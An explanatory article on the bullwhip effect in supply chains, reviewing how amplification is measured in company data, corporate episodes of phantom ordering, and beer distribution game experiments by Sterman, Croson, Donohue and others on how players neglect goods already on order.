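The average excess fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008. Electronic ordering was spreading around that time. Retailers sent 20% of their consumer product orders electronically in 1990 and nearly 60% in 1995, according to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review. Cheaper ordering removes one reason to batch orders, so the timing fits the operational explanation. But a computer that sends orders can also track what hasn't arrived, which would help managers who forget outstanding orders just as much.

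### Why the estimates depend on how researchers measure

Whether to count seasonal swings makes the largest visible difference, changing the share of industries with amplification in Cachon and colleagues' result from about half to four-fifths. A supplier deciding how large a factory to build cares about the total swing in its orders, including the predictable part. The unpredictable part matters more for studying judgement errors, because most managers expect seasonal changes such as the Christmas peak.

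Bray and Mendelson quote a related objection from Li Chen and Hau Lee, who was one of the three Stanford researchers behind the 1997 account. The usual measure counts all variation in orders as harmful, but Chen and Lee argue that it should be discounted to reflect how much uncertainty the supplier faces. An order that doubles every November costs the supplier less than one that doubles without warning.

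Measured amplification also depends on the length of the accounting period. The retailer in the Chen formula has an amplification ratio of 2.5 when orders and sales are measured weekly, 1.9 when they are added up by quarter, and 1.2 when they are added up by year. The ratio falls because the extra half unit ordered in one week and the half unit held back eight weeks later usually land in the same year and cancel out. The effect of batching disappears even faster. A firm that orders once a month looks steady in quarterly accounts, although its supplier is idle for most of each month. Quarterly company data therefore probably understate the amplification suppliers face day to day.

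Combining firms' data can raise or lower the estimate of amplification. Suppose a hundred firms all face the same swings in demand, and each adds independent swings with the same variance as demand. Every firm has an amplification ratio of 2, but the added swings mostly cancel, so the industry's ratio is 1.01. Combining can also raise the ratio, as with the five shops that order weekly. Each shop's daily orders have about 100 times the variance of its sales. Their combined ratio is 1 if they order on different days and about 500 if they all order on the same day.

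The records also rarely contain orders. Cachon and colleagues instead measured the goods flowing into an industry, and Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt (2017), in *In search of intra-industry bullwhips*, note that other researchers have used similar substitutes. If a retailer orders 200 units and the supplier can send only 100, the data show only the 100 received, so they miss much of the inflated ordering during shortages. Jin and colleagues broke the effect down inside companies to see whether it arises in shipping, manufacturing or ordering, which a single ratio for a whole company can't show.

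### Shortages and phantom orders

Individual episodes show more of what happened, but they come from companies where something went wrong. Several times in the 1980s, computer makers expected a shortage of memory chips, so they placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Orders rose sharply although chip use had not.

When Hewlett-Packard couldn't make enough of its LaserJet III printers, it began rationing them. Orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell how many came from real customers and how many from resellers who wanted a bigger share. When the company lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled. The unsold printers and the extra capacity cost it millions of dollars.

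Motorola couldn't meet demand for its mobile phones in the Christmas seasons of 1992 and 1993, and distributors had to turn customers away. Towards the end of 1994, the distributors ordered far more than they needed, to be safe. The company reported record earnings for that quarter. When investors realized that the phones were sitting in distributors' warehouses, Motorola's share price fell by almost 10%.

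The distributors had been short of phones two years running, so it is hard to call any of them foolish. Sterman also raises the question of whether buyers were acting reasonably during the petrol shortages in the New York area after Superstorm Sandy in 2012. One man waited in a half-mile queue with his tank three-quarters full and told the *New York Times* that nobody knew how long the shortage would last. That is a reasonable argument for filling up, but someone who was only frightened might say the same thing.

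Limiting purchases or letting people buy only every other day should shorten the queues if drivers are calculating, but Sterman thinks that if they are frightened, such rules could confirm their fear of a shortage and bring more people out. He allows that a real episode may involve both kinds of behavior. Similar hoarding and rationing followed the sudden rise in demand for masks and toilet paper early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

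### What order records cannot reveal about managers

A manager who undercounts the supply line can produce the same amplification ratio as one who counts all of it. Suppose two managers each run a shop with a four-week delivery time and sales that are independent from week to week. The first forecasts with an eight-week average and counts everything on order. The second never changes the forecast, counts only 34% of the supply line and orders 68% of the apparent shortfall. As long as orders stay above zero, both have a ratio of about 2.5, but the first manager needs better information about demand and the second needs a list of outstanding orders.

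Weekly records would distinguish these two. The forgetful manager's orders drift slowly up and down, with a week-to-week correlation of about 0.78, while the other manager's orders are uncorrelated from one week to the next. Researchers rarely have weekly records for many firms, and quarterly totals make the difference harder to see.

Even with complete records, a researcher might mistake sensible ordering for neglect of the supply line. A buyer who orders 200 units in a shortage, expecting to receive 100, should count only 100 of them as on the way. A researcher who fitted Sterman's ordering rule to that buyer's records would estimate a β of about 0.5 and could conclude that the buyer was neglecting half of the supply line. The same goes for a chip buyer who plans to cancel duplicate orders.

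*Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* states that earlier research had been unable to separate behavioural ordering from rational increases. The study estimated people's ordering habits in a laboratory experiment and simulated what those habits would cost a supply chain. Errors by the retailer mainly raised costs at the other stages, while errors by the wholesaler, distributor or factory raised costs at their own stage. How well the simulated costs apply to real companies depends on whether professionals order at work the way people do in the laboratory.

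If Sterman is right that firms mostly overlook their rivals' pipelines and not their own, the error may not be in any one firm's records. Suppose a city needs 1,000 more flats and ten developers each start 300. Each developer has an accurate record of its own 300, but nobody has counted the total of 3,000. Each sees high prices, assumes it can't affect the market, and keeps building after more than enough flats are under way. Sterman cites the housing boom of the early 2000s, which ended in the financial crisis of 2008, as an example of how little investors learn from earlier cycles of this kind.

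Information about delays also spreads slowly. Sterman cites a 1980 study finding that American firms' expectations of how long new plant and equipment would take to arrive lagged actual delivery times by 1.3 years. When delays are getting longer, a firm relying on the old figure will think it has enough on order when it doesn't, and will have to catch up later.

In a market like the one for flats, a study could measure every company's supply-line weight perfectly, find an average of 1, and still miss the neglect that produces the cycle, because each developer may track its own projects but ignore its competitors'. Detecting this neglect would require the total number of flats under construction across the city and evidence of whether developers considered that total when deciding to build.

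## The 1989 beer game experiment

The beer distribution game provides the weekly order records that company data usually lack. Sterman published his analysis of it in *Management Science* in 1989, but most of the detail here comes from his 1987 working paper. His 2015 chapter, which cites the published article, reports the same number of players, fit and average β, but describes a few other results differently.

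### The rules

Four players sit along a board and run the four stages of a supply chain, which are the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Pennies stand for cases of beer, and players write their orders on slips of paper. Each week the retailer turns over the top card of a deck to learn customer demand, ships that much beer if it is in stock, and puts the card face down. The other players never see the cards, only the order slips from the stage they supply, which arrive late.

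Each player decides only how much beer to order each week. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive according to one passage of the working paper and four according to another, and Sterman uses four in his calculations. The wait is longer if the supplier has run out. Only the factory has a fixed delay, because it brews its own beer and has no limit on capacity.

At the start, each stage has 12 cases in stock, and 4 cases a week are moving through every part of the chain. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, then 8 a week from then on. Sterman chose this single step over a more realistic pattern to keep the analysis simple. Any later rise and fall must come from the players.

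Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.00 a week. A team's score is its total cost across all four stages. Every player puts $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest score takes it all, so a winner typically collects about $4.

Players may not talk about the game, within a team or across teams. The game leader answers questions about the rules but not about strategy or demand. Everyone orders 4 cases a week at first, to learn the routine, and then orders freely. The leader announces a game of 50 weeks but stops it at about week 36, so that players can't run down their stock in time for the end. The introduction and play together take about 90 minutes, so each week gets at most two and a half minutes on average.

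The ban on talking doesn't stop all communication, because the players sit side by side, can see how many pennies the others have, and tend to get loud. The factory's orders peaked at about the same time as the distributor's, and Sterman suggests that factory players may have been watching the distributor's stock.

The game works as a test only with people who don't know its trick. According to iSixSigma's *The Beer Distribution Game*, a guide for organizers, players must either be new to the game or agree not to give the trick away. The game remains popular. MIT Technology Review's *The Beer Game* (2013) describes a session for MIT's new management students with about 400 participants, which Sterman was running for the 25th year in a row.

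### Eleven games out of 48

Sterman collected 48 games (192 players) over four years and kept 11 of them (44 players). The players wrote their own records by hand, and he used a computer model of the game to check whether the figures added up. If any of the four players in a game was off by more than a few cases for more than a few weeks, he dropped the whole game. The remaining players were undergraduate, MBA and doctoral students at MIT's management school, executives on short courses, and senior executives from a large computer company.

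Sterman discarded three-quarters of the data because of errors in the records, which would normally be a serious weakness. He found that the games with the wildest swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the games he kept lean towards people who understood the task and played it well. He concludes that the selection, if anything, makes his players look better than they were. This argument is convincing for costs and the size of the swings, but less direct for β, because he gives no estimates for the discarded players and their faulty records would be a poor basis for any.

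### What the teams did

The table shows averages over the 11 games. The benchmark is the cost Sterman obtained by simulating the game with well-chosen settings for his ordering rule.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of the largest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of weekly orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
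| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

In almost every game the retailer's stock fell first, then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more as their stock fell. Backlogs peaked between weeks 20 and 25, averaging 35 cases. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and between weeks 25 and 30 the average stock peaked at 40 cases, more than three times its starting level. Players then cut their orders sharply. The full cycle took 21 weeks on average, although customers had been buying the same 8 cases a week since week 5.

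The game stops about 31 weeks after demand rises, so each team had time for roughly one and a half cycles. That is long enough to show an overshoot in both directions, but too short to show whether the swings would eventually have died out.

Sterman reported in 1987 that orders were amplified sevenfold between the customer and the factory, while his 2015 chapter gives a factor of four. Both figures seem to describe the same games. Customer orders rose by 4 cases, from 4 to 8, and factory orders rose by 28, from 4 to 32, so the factory's increase was seven times the customers' and its peak was four times theirs. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's.

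The average team spent $2,028, against a benchmark of $204. Wholesalers and distributors, in the middle of the chain, did worst, spending about 12 times their benchmarks, compared with 8 times for retailers and 7 times for factories. Retailers had the advantage of seeing steady demand and factories had a short, reliable delay, while wholesalers had neither.

Other groups have done about as badly. MIT News described a session for executives in which two teams finished with costs of $2,665 and $2,599, compared with an average of around $2,000. One team's backlog grew from 8 cases to 152.

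### Is ten times the benchmark a fair comparison?

The game is too complicated to solve for the best possible play, so Sterman simulated it with his ordering rule and searched for the settings with the lowest total cost, using the same settings at every stage except the factory's target. The best settings were α = 1, β = 1, a forecast that never changes, and a combined target for stock and supply line (S′) of 28, or 20 for the factory. Because better rules might exist, he treats the resulting cost as an upper limit on the lowest possible cost.

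The benchmark also relies on hindsight, because only someone who knew that customers would settle on 8 cases a week could have picked an S′ of 28 in advance. With that S′ and the forecast fixed at 4, a manager orders 32 minus the sum of the stock and the supply line. Orders therefore settle at 8 a week when stock and supply line total 24, or three weeks of orders. If those three orders are still in transit, the stage has no inventory and no backlog, so it incurs no costs.

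Players who knew nothing about demand could still have done much better by copying each incoming order and never trying to correct their stock. If beer takes four weeks to arrive, or three at the factory, a team that does this builds up a total backlog of 24 cases across the chain, which it never clears. Its costs over 36 weeks come to about $800. The average real team spent $2,028, two and a half times as much. So part of the gap between $2,028 and $204 reflects things the players couldn't have known, but most of their extra cost came from their attempts to correct their stock.

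### Estimating how much of the supply line each player counted

Sterman fitted the ordering rule from his 1987 paper to each player separately, estimating α, β, S′, and how quickly the player's forecast adjusts to incoming orders.

For every combination of the four numbers on a fine grid, Sterman calculated what the rule would have ordered each week, given the player's actual stock and supply line. His estimate was the combination with the smallest sum of squared differences between these orders and the player's real ones. In effect, this estimates β by comparing weeks when the player had similar stock but different amounts on order. β is near 0 if the amount on order made no difference to what the player ordered, and near 1 if an extra unit on order reduced the player's orders as much as an extra unit in stock.

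The rule fitted well. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders (R²), with a median of 76%. R² was below 50% for six of the 44 players.

The average α was 0.26, so a typical player ordered about a quarter of the perceived gap each week. Four players never reacted to their stock (α = 0), so β, the share of the supply line a player counted, can't be calculated for them. The other 40 had an average β of 0.34, where the best value is 1. Nine had a β of exactly 0, and only five counted more than two-thirds of the supply line. Sterman's 2015 chapter reports from the same estimates that a quarter of the players counted more than half of it.

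Individual estimates are less certain than the average. For 15 players, the estimate of β was not statistically different from 0. They may have ignored the supply line, or one short game may have given too little data to tell. Estimates of the forecasting speed were worse, and two-thirds of them were not statistically different from 0. Forecasting speed was hardest to estimate for retailers, because their customers' orders barely changed and any speed would have given nearly the same forecast.

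Sterman also estimated players' targets for stock and for the supply line by comparing S′ with β across players. The stock target came out at 13.9 cases, close to the 12 cases everyone started with. He had expected players to aim for about their starting stock, since they had no time to work out a better target. The supply-line target came out at 8.4 cases, but a four-week wait and orders of 4 cases a week require at least 16. Players apparently underestimated how long beer takes to arrive, in addition to undercounting what they had ordered. The supply-line estimate is less certain, because differences in β accounted for only 9% of the variation in S′.

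Sterman then replaced all the players with their fitted rules and ran the games again. Simulated costs were close to the real costs on average but predicted individual players' costs only loosely, with an R² of 0.40. The simulated players' costs were about 5% lower than those of the real players, who often changed their orders from week to week in ways the rule could not capture.

Players often object that they considered far more than a formula includes. Sterman responds with a graph of five games and asks readers to guess which one is a simulation. In the simulation, all four players use the average estimates of α and β, with a little random noise added. This shows that an average α and β are enough to produce the whole pattern, though it doesn't prove that people think in terms of the formula.

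The $204 benchmark uses the same rule as the players, so their excess costs came from the weights they gave its parts.

### The Grizzly and Suds factories

Each team named its brewery, and Sterman compares two of the factories. The player at the Grizzly factory had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. Around week 15 the distributor's orders rose, emptied the factory's stock and left it with a backlog. The player ordered about two-thirds of the shortage, saw no new beer the next week, and ordered two-thirds of the shortage again. Because brewing takes three weeks, the player did this three times before any of the extra beer arrived. If the shortage had stayed the same size, those three orders would have added up to almost twice the shortage.

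Grizzly's factory orders reached 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, when the backlog was largest. The factory's stock later peaked at 69 cases. By then the distributor also had too much beer and was ordering only about 5 cases a week, so the factory could not clear its surplus. The distributor's orders had earlier risen from 4 to 20 cases and the factory's from 4 to 50, an amplification ratio of 2.9.

The Suds factory received a bigger shock. Its distributor's orders rose to 50 cases in week 20, but the player had an α of 0.35 and a β of 1.05, and so counted slightly more than the whole supply line. The player's orders started to fall before the backlog peaked, because enough beer was already brewing to clear it. The factory's orders rose 0.85 times as much as the distributor's, so this player reduced the swing that came up the chain.

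The comparison doesn't isolate β, because the Grizzly player also reacted almost twice as strongly to shortages. With a delay this short, a player who ignored the supply line would still overshoot at an α of 0.35, but the swings would die out. Grizzly's α of 0.65 is just above the point where they stop dying out. Suds does show that a player in the position with the least information and the most volatile orders could keep the factory fairly steady without knowing customer demand.

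### What the players thought had happened

After the game, Sterman asked players to draw customer demand as they had imagined it. Most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases a week to a peak between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Factory and distributor players tended to draw the biggest waves. Only a few players drew a nearly flat line. When he revealed the actual demand, many were shocked, and some didn't believe it.

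Most players felt helpless during the game and blamed the customers, who they thought had ordered more and more beer and then stopped just as the beer arrived. Few suggested that their own orders were the cause. Players can also blame their teammates. In the executive session that MIT News described, one player thought the distributor and factory hadn't sent him enough beer.

The factory players were wrong to think that the swings in their orders had started with the customers, but they had some grounds for this belief. Their orders did surge and collapse, and they had never seen a customer's card. Sterman does not count the players' answers. He shows one typical set of drawings and says that most players in each session answered this way, so this evidence is less rigorous than his estimates of β.

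How players explain their poor results determines what they try next. When Sterman asked how they could do better, many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand. Better forecasts would have helped a little, but a player who ignored the supply line entirely (β = 0) would have ordered too much even with a perfect forecast. Players who blame customers also have no reason to change how they order, so more practice may not improve their play much. Sterman's evidence for this is indirect, because he didn't follow the same people over repeated games.

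### What the experiment leaves open

Players bet only $1. Sterman admits that experimental economists usually insist on larger payments tied to performance, but he cites several experiments in which higher rewards failed to improve performance or made it worse. He also says the bets motivated players strongly. The experiment didn't test how people would play with their jobs at risk.

A low β could be partly sensible because the other players were unpredictable. Suppose a wholesaler needs 8 cases a week and the distributor falls behind, so beer takes six weeks to arrive instead of four. The wholesaler now needs 48 cases on order instead of 32, and is right not to cut orders when the supply line grows by 16. But Sterman's rule assumes that each player has a fixed target for the supply line, because players couldn't see the current delay. Fitting the rule to this wholesaler's orders would make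 the estimate of β too low, because the 16 extra cases would count as beer the wholesaler had ignored.

Late deliveries can't explain why factory players underweighted the supply line, because the factory is the only stage whose beer always arrives on time. The ten factory players for whom Sterman could estimate β had an average of about 0.25, the lowest of any stage, and four of them had a β of 0. Ten players is a small group, however.

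Finally, the players didn't know what customer demand would be, so Lee and colleagues' argument that it is reasonable to treat a jump in orders as a sign of future demand may apply. Sterman's rule allows for this by estimating each player's forecast separately from β, but most of the forecasting estimates were too imprecise to show how players formed their expectations. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) addressed this problem by telling every player the distribution of demand before the game began.

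## Beer game experiments that removed the other explanations

Croson and Donohue told participants that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each whole number equally likely, and kept this message on the board in large letters throughout the computerized game. One week's demand therefore didn't help predict the next week's, and the best forecast was always 4 cases. This removed the last operational cause of the bullwhip effect, so the factory's orders should have varied no more than customers' purchases.

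The 44 players were business undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. They played in 11 teams for 48 weeks without knowing when the game would end. Each earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on where their team's cost fell between the lowest and the highest. Sterman's winner-takes-all bet gave teams that fell behind little reason to keep trying.

The table gives the average variance of weekly orders in this study and in a second study, described below, where players could also see each other's stock. The figure for customers is the variance implied by the announced rule.

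| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock hidden | 6.7 | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Stock shown to everyone | 6.7 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |
| Reduction | – | 6% | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Knowing the demand distribution did little to reduce amplification inside the chain. With stock hidden, the variance of the factory's orders was 5.4 times that of the retailer's, compared with 5.5 times in Sterman's games.

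Croson and Donohue estimated each player's ordering habits with a plain regression, because players who know the demand distribution don't need the forecasting part of Sterman's rule. On average, an extra case in stock cut the next order by 0.24 cases, and an extra case on order cut it by 0.03. Under the best policy, either would cut it by a whole case. The ratio of the two gives a β of about 0.13. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than the stock. One retailer counted nearly every case on order, and without that player, the average cut for an extra case on order falls to less than 0.01.

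Croson and Donohue also ran the game informally with 20 members of a logistics managers' association. They dropped one team because its distributor and factory players had colluded, although that team performed worst. In the other four teams, the variance of orders grew 2.3-fold from retailer to factory. This growth was smaller than among the students, but many of the managers already knew the game. Fifteen of the 16 managers gave the supply line less weight than the stock, and their average weights imply a β of about 0.09.

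### Letting everyone see the stock

In the second study, another 44 students played the same game, but every screen had a chart of all four players' stock or backlog. Croson and Donohue thought this might help players keep track of their orders, because a player who can see that the supplier has run out knows why a delivery is late.

When players could see the stock at all four positions, 42 of the 44 still gave the supply line less weight than their own stock, and the average weights imply a β of about 0.15. Orders did become steadier, mostly for distributors and factories. Croson and Donohue suggest that these players watched their customers' stock and could tell when a large order was coming. They conclude that a company with a limited budget should start by sharing retailers' stock figures with the factory. But every player saw the figures for all four positions, so the experiment can't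 show which ones were useful.

The improvement is less certain than the paper suggests. Croson and Donohue reported a p-value of 0.028 for the overall fall in order variance, from a test they described as two-tailed. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, recalculated it from the original data as 0.055. The published figure is the one-tailed value, which is about half of that. The test also treats the 88 players as independent, but the four players in each team affect each other's orders, so the effective sample size is closer to 22, the number of teams.

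Katok and Hyndman were preparing to repeat the experiment, aiming for 254 students at each of two universities. Their work was part of a project to repeat ten prominent experiments. *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023) describes the project as the first large-scale replication effort in the field. According to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, six of the ten papers replicated fully and two partly. That total isn't evidence for any single paper, and the benefit of shared stock figures remains uncertain from the original data. The finding that players underweight the supply line doesn't depend on this test, and 86 of the 88 players did so.

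### Four cases a week, and everyone knows it

Demand in these games still varied from week to week, so players had some reason to hold a safety stock. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (Croson, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) also removed that reason by having customers buy 4 cases every week. The experimenters announced this publicly, displayed it on every screen and used a quiz to check that everyone understood. Each stage started with no inventory and exactly enough on order to meet demand. If all four players had ordered 4 cases every week, the team's cost would have been zero.

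Each of the 160 students played one of four versions, with 40 students per version. The table shows a retailer's figure in brackets where a fair comparison requires it.

| Version | Median standard deviation of orders | α | β | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.7 (retailers 3.9) | 0.47 | 0.08 | $9,151 (retailers $336) |
| Best policy announced | 5.4 (retailers 2.5) | 0.28 | 0.10 | $3,396 (retailers $122) |
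| Best policy announced, three computer partners | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | $47 |
| Baseline with 12 spare cases per stage | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 | $1,890 |

In the baseline, no team stayed close to 4 cases a week, and the factory players' largest orders averaged 215 cases. These figures exclude the most extreme teams (two of the ten in the baseline), and Croson and colleagues report that their findings hold whether or not those teams are included.

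Players had no operational reason to amplify orders and no uncertainty about customer demand. Their only uncertainty was whether the other people in the chain would order sensibly. Croson and colleagues call this *coordination risk*. Some players wrote afterwards that they knew 4 was the right order but doubted that their teammates did. One retailer tried to keep 4 cases in stock "just in case something happened along the line".

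Players who try to build a reserve because they fear their supplier is unreliable make that supplier look unreliable. The shelf starts empty, so they can build a reserve only by ordering more than 4. The supplier has no spare stock either, so it falls behind and orders more from its own supplier.

The estimated targets fit this account. The median S′, which combines the targets for stock and supply line, was 4.4 in the baseline. A player with a β of 0.08 who knew that 16 cases should be on order would add only 1.3 to S′ for them, which leaves a desired stock of about 3 cases. Croson and colleagues read the low S′ as evidence that players underestimated the delay. It could equally come from a low β and a small desired stock, because a player who gives the supply line little weight adds little to S′ for it.

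### Announcing the answer

In the second version, the experimenters publicly announced the best policy, which was for each player to order just enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to 16 cases, or 12 at the factory. All the players therefore knew the policy and knew that the others knew it.

Orders became much steadier, with a median standard deviation of 5.4 instead of 15.7. But β barely changed, from 0.08 to 0.10, even though the instructions explicitly told players to include their outstanding orders.

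The opening weeks show how little of the instruction players took in. Croson and colleagues counted the players who ordered something other than 4 cases before anything around them had changed. In the baseline, 72% did so, ordering 2.6 cases too many on average. After the announcement, 75% did so, and the average excess rose to 6.3. A player who aimed for 16 but counted only half of the 12 cases already on order would have ordered 10 in the first week, which is 6 too many. Croson and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would explain why players could follow the announcement and still do worse at the start. The median S′ also rose, from 4.4 to 8.3, as if players had adopted a larger target without subtracting the whole supply line from it.

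In the third version, each person played with three computers programmed to follow the best policy, and knew it, so any shortage was the player's own doing. Most players faced steady orders of 4, as retailers do in every version, so retailers are the fair comparison. The standard deviation of orders was 1.7, against 3.9 for baseline retailers. Nine of the 40 players ordered 4 cases every week and incurred no costs. Among the others, the median supply-line weight β was 0.14, not significantly higher than in the baseline. Overall, 69% of players still departed from 4 without prompting.

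These results support coordination risk less firmly than they first appear to, because the announcement both taught players a good policy and assured them that their teammates had heard it. Croson and colleagues could have separated these effects by giving some players the policy privately, but they didn't run that version. The cleanest test of trust compares retailers who had heard the announcement with people who had heard it and also had computer partners. The standard deviation was 2.5 in the first group and 1.7 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.43). The announcement helped, but the experiments don't establish how much of the benefit came from trusting teammates.

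### Steadier orders with the same blind spot

Players in the later versions ignored about as much of the supply line as before, so something else must have made orders more stable. Croson and colleagues considered whether the announcement had stopped players from making unprompted changes, but data from the opening weeks rule that out. Their remaining candidate is a drop in the adjustment rate, α, from 0.47 in the baseline to between 0.24 and 0.28 in the other versions. This fits the theory, which predicts that players who ignore the supply line destabilize orders less when they adjust more gradually.

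The drop in α is statistically marginal (p-values between 0.066 and 0.12) and explains only part of the improvement. When Croson and colleagues simulated the game with the median baseline settings for all four players, the total cost was $1,650. Reducing α to 0.28 cut it to $1,332, a 19% saving, while the real teams' median cost fell by 63%. The simulated baseline cost was also far below the real one of $9,151, because median settings leave out the rashest players, who can ruin a whole team's result.

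Players who ignored more of the supply line also did not compensate by reacting more gently. Croson and colleagues calculated the best α for each level of β and found no significant correlation between the two among their players. Players who were vaguely aware of forgetting orders, and were cautious because of it, should have shown a correlation.

### Why spare stock helped

The fourth version repeated the baseline, with no announcement and no computers, but gave every stage 12 cases in stock at the start. A team that ordered 4 cases throughout would pay $1,152 to carry those 48 cases for 48 weeks, while a baseline team that did the same would pay nothing. But real teams did far better with the spare stock, at a median cost of $1,890, about a fifth of the baseline median.

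Croson and colleagues call this reserve *coordination stock*. It protects against other players' mistakes, whereas ordinary safety stock protects against unpredictable customer demand. Players who want a reserve already have one, so they don't need to place the extra orders that set off the first shortage. When a large order does arrive, the stage can fill it from stock instead of passing on a delay.

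Spare stock may also change how people react. Croson and colleagues compare it to the distance between cars. A driver who follows closely has to brake hard whenever the car ahead slows, while one who keeps a longer distance can ease off the accelerator. The fall in α from 0.47 to 0.26 fits this comparison, but they say it needs further experiments. The saving also depends on the game charging twice as much for a missing case as for a spare one. For goods that spoil or soon become obsolete, the reserve could cost more than the swings it prevents.

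### Hoarding and phantom orders

Croson and colleagues dropped one baseline team from their main analysis. Its retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, but its wholesaler's orders reached 30,000 and its distributor's 20,000, while customers kept buying 4. Sterman's rule explained less than 5% of the variation in the wholesaler's and distributor's orders because it uses fixed targets, which can't produce orders that large.

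Dogan and Sterman (2005), in *When Less Leads to More*, tried a rule in which players raise their supply-line target when the wait for deliveries seems to get longer. In one version, players estimate the wait by dividing the amount on order by the amount that arrived that week.

Suppose a wholesaler who expects to sell 4 cases a week has 32 on order, and only 2 arrive this week. The wait appears to be 16 weeks, so the wholesaler wants 4 × 16 = 64 cases on order and orders more. The distributor, already short, falls further behind. If only one case arrives in a week when 64 are on order, the wait appears to be 64 weeks and the target rises to 256 cases. Dogan and Sterman call this *phantom ordering*. *Hoarding* is the related habit of wanting more stock on the shelf when goods seem scarce.

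Unlike the resellers who competed for rationed printers, players in the beer game never have good reason to inflate their orders, because each supplier has only one customer and a bigger order can't bring the beer any sooner.

Dogan and Sterman studied 240 players in games with constant, publicly known demand. The moving target didn't improve the fit for players as a whole, but it helped considerably with 16 players whom the standard rule described badly. For the 11 who weren't running a factory, the median share of variation explained rose from 28% to 59%. The gain was significantly smaller when Dogan and Sterman held the expected wait at four weeks, which suggests that the apparent delay was driving the orders. Croson and colleagues tested a rule with moving targets for both stock and supply line and found strong evidence of hoarding or phantom ordering in about 20% of their players.

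Sterman and Dogan (2015) study this behavior in full in *"I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here"*. They found that 22% of players placed orders more than 25 times the known demand, or over 100 cases in a week. *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, which Sterman wrote during the pandemic, describes the feedback loop. A player orders a little extra, the supplier runs out, and the player takes the late delivery as proof that the supplier is unreliable and orders more. By ordering extra to protect against unreliable partners, each player becomes unreliable too.

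Sterman attributes this to impulses to hoard that evolved when food was scarce and that stress can trigger. The explanation is plausible for shoppers in March 2020, but the experiments didn't test it, since they recorded orders and not emotions. The bonus scheme may also explain some of the giant orders. The worst team received no bonus, so players who thought their team was doing badly had little to lose by ordering a huge amount.

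### What a low β means

A low β describes how a player's orders respond to the supply line. It doesn't establish why, and the experiments bear on several explanations.

The most natural explanation is that players forget goods on order, either because they don't realize those goods should count or because they fail to keep track of them. The announcement should have fixed the first problem, but β stayed at 0.10. Computer partners should have made keeping track easier, since players no longer had to guess what their teammates would do, but β rose only to 0.14. The version with computer partners could still have missed a modest improvement, because the 95% confidence interval for a typical player's β was 0.5 wide and only 26 players gave usable estimates.

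Oliva and Gonçalves (2005), in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, point out that the supply line doesn't affect players' costs, and that the form their own players used had no space to calculate it. They cite an earlier experiment in which players improved after the researchers advised them to adjust for unfilled orders and told them how many there were. When the same researchers gave players a sound ordering policy without explaining the reason for it, the players didn't use it. Announcing the target of 16 did little to raise β, perhaps because players need to see the amount on order and understand why it matters.

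Distrust of suppliers would also lower β, for example when a buyer orders 200 units in a shortage and expects to receive 100. Çoban (2010), in *Kamçı Etkisi Üzerine Yeni Bakış Açıları*, a master's thesis based on beer game experiments, names "supply risk" as an important cause of the bullwhip effect. The best evidence against distrust as the main reason for low β comes from the experiments with computer partners, where players knew that the machines would order correctly and still ignored most of the supply line.

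Factories offer a second test because their beer always arrives on schedule, but the results conflict. Croson and colleagues found no significant difference in β between stages, and Sterman's factory players had the lowest average β of any stage. But Oliva and Gonçalves found that factory players cut orders by 0.43 cases for each extra case in stock and by 0.09 for each extra case on order, a β of about 0.2, while players at the other stages didn't cut orders at all in response to the supply line. The response was significant for 52% of factory players and 21% of the others. So a predictable delivery time may help people account for beer on order, though far from completely.

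Oliva and Gonçalves tested whether fear of backlog was the explanation. A backlog costs twice as much as spare stock, and their players had seen customers pleading for beer, so the researchers expected players to order disproportionately more once they owed beer to customers. They analysed 25 games played by Harvard MBA students, who worked in pairs at each stage.

The students responded less to shortages once they had a backlog. While they had stock, they ordered about 0.21 extra cases for each case they were short of a target of about 8. Once the stock fell below zero, the orders stopped rising. Pairs of students added about 1.7 cases to the last order they had received, whether they owed 2 cases or 40. Oliva and Gonçalves then used simulation to find the cheapest rule for a player who looks only at stock and incoming orders. Orders under that rule also did not depend on the size of the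 backlog, and the rule used by players outside the factory cost only 2.5% more. Reacting strongly to a backlog lowered costs only when owing a case cost more than ten times as much as holding one.

On this evidence, the typical player isn't panicking. Ordering cautiously when the backlog is large is a good way to limit the harm done by ignoring the supply line. But Oliva and Gonçalves had removed three games because orders varied so much, and their software rejected any order above 99 cases. Their results describe most players, while most of the evidence for hoarding comes from a minority whose orders were too extreme for this kind of analysis.

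### How much depends on the fitted rule

Oliva and Gonçalves argue that Sterman's average β of 0.34 was too high because his method didn't allow negative estimates. If players ignore the supply line, chance will push some estimates of β above zero and some below. Setting the negative estimates to zero makes the average positive.

Croson and Donohue's regressions had no such limit, and their results support this. For 18 of their 44 players with stock hidden, the estimated effect of the supply line had the wrong sign, meaning that these players ordered slightly more when more was already on the way. The study's β of 0.13 is well below Sterman's, although the change in demand could also explain some of the difference.

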